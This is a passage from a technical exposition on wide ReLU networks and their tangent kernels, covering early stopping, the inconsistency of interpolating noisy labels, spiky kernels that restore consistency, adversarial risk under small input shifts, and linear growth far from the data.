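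This result seems to conflict with the common observation that networks generalise well after fitting all their training labels. Lai and colleagues suggest that experimenters often stop when every training label is classified correctly, which can happen long before the loss is close to zero. They replaced 0%, 30% or 60% of the labels with random ones in a synthetic task and in CIFAR-10. The more labels they replaced, the longer the network trained past its best stopping time before it classified every label correctly. With clean labels in the synthetic task, the two times almost coincided. These experiments support the explanation, but the theorem does not cover the ordinary convolutional network they trained on CIFAR-10.

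The kernel's roughness does not by itself worsen the convergence rate for a smooth target, provided training stops earlier. Hou and colleagues' more general theorem gives the right stopping time for a target in H^s as n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), for any s above d/2. With one input and s = 2, this is n^(2/5), or about 16 for a thousand samples, and the error falls like n^(−4/5). Bietti and Mairal had suggested that the tangent kernel may estimate poorly when data are scarce. The theorem does not rule this out, because its constants are unspecified and choosing the stopping time requires knowing s.

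### Interpolation in higher dimensions

Interpolating noisy data also fails with more input dimensions. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) proved that kernel methods whose RKHS is a Sobolev space on the sphere are inconsistent if they nearly interpolate the training data. Their expected error stays above a fixed multiple of the noise variance as the number of samples grows, whereas a consistent estimator's error tends to zero. The theorem covers deep ReLU tangent kernels in any fixed dimension.

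The failure can occur even without exact interpolation. Under somewhat stricter assumptions, Haas and colleagues proved that it occurs for any function whose training error is at least a fixed percentage below the noise variance and whose norm is at most a constant times that of the smallest-norm interpolant. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) shows that, for a broad class of kernels that depend only on x − y, adjusting the kernel's width to the data does not prevent the failure.

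The slopes of an interpolant are even less reliable than its values. On a line with n equally spaced points, neighbouring labels differ by about 1.4σ through noise alone, so the slope between them is wrong by about 1.4σn. Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, gives a general lower bound for errors that include a fractional derivative. For the tangent kernel with one input, including even a half-order derivative makes the squared error grow almost in proportion to n.

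All of these results keep the input dimension fixed while the number of samples grows. Haas and colleagues note that other studies have found that interpolating noisy labels can be harmless when the dimension grows too.

### Spikes that make interpolation harmless on average

Haas and colleagues also showed that a kernel method can interpolate noisy labels in a fixed dimension and still be consistent. They add to an ordinary kernel a second one that is extremely narrow, with height ρ. The narrow part is close to zero for any two different training points, so it adds ρ only to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. Away from the training points the prediction is then

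k(x)ᵀ(K + ρI)⁻¹y,

where k and K belong to the ordinary kernel. This is kernel ridge regression, a standard method that tolerates noise because it does not fit the labels exactly. At the training points, the narrow part makes up the difference.

If the only training point has label 1, the ordinary kernel equals 1 there, and ρ = 0.25, then the smooth part of the prediction at that point is 1/1.25 = 0.8 and a spike adds the remaining 0.2. As the spikes get narrower, the chance that a random test point lands on one becomes negligible.

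One can produce similar spikes in a neural network by changing its activation function. Haas and colleagues used approximately

max(0, t) + 0.014 · sin(100t + π/4)

in a network with 20,000 hidden units and trained it on 15 noisy points on a circle. The network fitted every point and its test error was close to the best possible, whereas the ordinary ReLU network overfitted. When they kept the trained weights but removed the sine from the activation, the spikes disappeared and the smooth part of the prediction remained.

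In some cases, adding the narrow kernel leaves the RKHS the same and changes its norm only by constant factors. Two kernels can therefore have the same Sobolev space and still generalise very differently. The smoothness index gives the best possible rate, but it does not show whether a particular fit achieves it.

### Small adversarial shifts

A random test point is unlikely to hit a narrow spike, but an adversary can look for one. Hou and colleagues use the adversarial risk to measure how much error this can cause. The adversary may replace each test point X, drawn from the training distribution, with any x′ in the unit cube within distance r of X. The risk is the largest squared error |f̂(x′) − f*(X)|², averaged over test points and training sets, where f̂ is the estimate.

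For targets in H^s with a norm below a fixed limit, they prove that the best achievable risk is of the order

r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

The second term is the usual error from finitely many noisy samples. The first term remains even with unlimited data, because the definition compares f̂(x′) with the true value at X, not at x′. A perfect estimate f̂ = f* therefore has a positive risk wherever f* changes within distance r.

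Wide ReLU networks reach this rate without adversarial training, provided training stops at the time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)) given above. The stopping time does not depend on r. The table gives the exponents for targets as smooth as the kernel's own space, s = (d + 1)/2. The last two columns assume a million samples and set all constants to 1.

| Inputs d | Smoothness s | Optimal risk | Stopping time | Second term | Shift r at which both terms are equal |
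|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | r² + n^(−2/3) | n^(2/3) | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 9 | 5 | r² + n^(−10/19) | n^(10/19) | 0.0007 | 0.026 |

The error falls more slowly in nine dimensions, even though the target has five derivatives instead of one. Reducing the second term tenfold takes about 32 times as many samples in one dimension and 79 times as many in nine.

The table has r² rather than r because f cannot change at the maximum Hölder-½ rate everywhere. That rate, a multiple of √r over a distance r, would give a squared error of order r. With one input, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the squared change near x by r times the integral of f′² over the points within r of x. Each point enters this integral for a range of x no longer than 2r, so the average over uniformly distributed inputs is at most 2r²∫f′². At r = 0.01, this bound is 0.0002∫f′², compared with 0.01∫f′² for a single worst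 point. The feature map's roughness therefore allows large changes near a few test points, but it doesn't raise the average risk above order r² when early stopping keeps the norm bounded.

### Why interpolants are vulnerable

If training continues until the network fits all the noisy labels, the adversarial risk grows with the number of samples n. Hou and colleagues prove that for Gaussian noise this risk is at least a constant times log(n·r^d), provided n·r^d tends to infinity.

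More training data helps the adversary, though only slowly. The ball of radius r around a test point contains on the order of n·r^d training points, and the interpolant passes through each of their labels, so the adversary can move to the one with the largest noise. With 1,000 training points spread uniformly on a line of length 1 and r = 0.05, about 100 are within reach, and the largest of 100 noise values averages 2.5σ. With a million training points, about 100,000 are within reach and the largest noise value averages 4.4σ.

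The proof uses only the fact that the tangent kernel's fit passes through the labels, so it also applies to a Gaussian kernel, whose feature map is Lipschitz, and to any other method that interpolates noisy labels. Fitting the noise causes this vulnerability, and a smoother kernel would not prevent it.

The result is also much weaker in high dimensions. With nine inputs and r = 0.1, a ball fills about 3 billionths of the cube's volume, so around 300 million uniformly spread samples are needed to put one training point in the ball on average. With fewer samples, the adversary usually has no point with a noisy label within reach, so the argument does not apply.

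Hou and colleagues extend the lower bound to training that stops before exact interpolation but after time n^(6/d + 1). For one-dimensional inputs this time is n^7, but Lai and colleagues found that the network already joins the points almost exactly after a time proportional to n² log n. The theorem therefore leaves a long gap between the best stopping time and the time after which it guarantees poor generalisation.

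Their experiments partly fill this gap. They computed the kernel's predictions for a noisy sine wave with one input, a similar task with five inputs, and diabetes data with ten. For shifts of 0, 0.02 and 0.05, the risk first fell with training time and then rose. It rose steeply with one input and levelled off at a higher value in the other two tasks. In the five-input task, a ball of radius 0.05 would contain only 0.0007 of 400 training points on average, so the rise there must come mainly from ordinary overfitting.

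They also tried to repair the overfitted predictions by averaging over randomly shifted inputs and discarding the extreme values. This kept the risk stable with one input but worked poorly in the other two tasks.

### Consistent but not robust

The spiky estimators of Haas and colleagues also interpolate, so the same lower bound applies to them. Hou and colleagues add a narrow exponential kernel of height n^(−1/5) and width n^(−3/d) to the tangent kernel. With one-dimensional inputs and 1,000 samples, the spikes are about a billionth wide and together cover roughly two millionths of the interval. They barely affect the average error, but an adversary who can move an input by 0.05 can reach about a hundred of them.

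The height n^(−1/5) appears to be too small for five or more inputs. It corresponds to ridge regression with so little regularisation that the inconsistency theorem of Haas and colleagues, proved on the sphere, would apply to the smooth part of the prediction. A taller spike avoids this. The vulnerability doesn't depend on the height, because the estimator passes through the noisy labels at any height.

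Haas and colleagues removed the sine from the activation function after training, and the network then no longer fit the training data exactly. The lower bound does not apply to such a network, but neither group tested whether it is robust.

### Why none of this covers inputs far along a ray

The guarantees for early stopping apply to test points drawn from the training distribution. Hou and colleagues let an adversary shift these points slightly, but only within the unit cube. The Sobolev description is also limited to bounded regions. On the whole space, functions fitted by the tangent kernel typically grow linearly, so the integral of their square is infinite and they belong to no H^s with s ≥ 0.

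Early stopping changes the slope of this growth but does not remove it. With one training point x₁ of length 1, label y and no biases, the prediction at tx₁ after training time τ is

(1 − exp(−2τ)) · y · t.

Stopping at τ = 1 reduces the slope from y to 0.86y, but the prediction still grows without limit as t increases. A network can therefore have the best possible adversarial risk inside the cube and make arbitrarily large predictions outside it.

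The step from the kernel to a finite network is restricted in the same way. Hou and colleagues show that, within distance R of the origin, the two differ by at most a multiple of R²·m^(−1/12)·√(log m), where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. If we ignore the logarithm, the network must be about 4,000 times as wide to halve this bound, and doubling R quadruples the bound.
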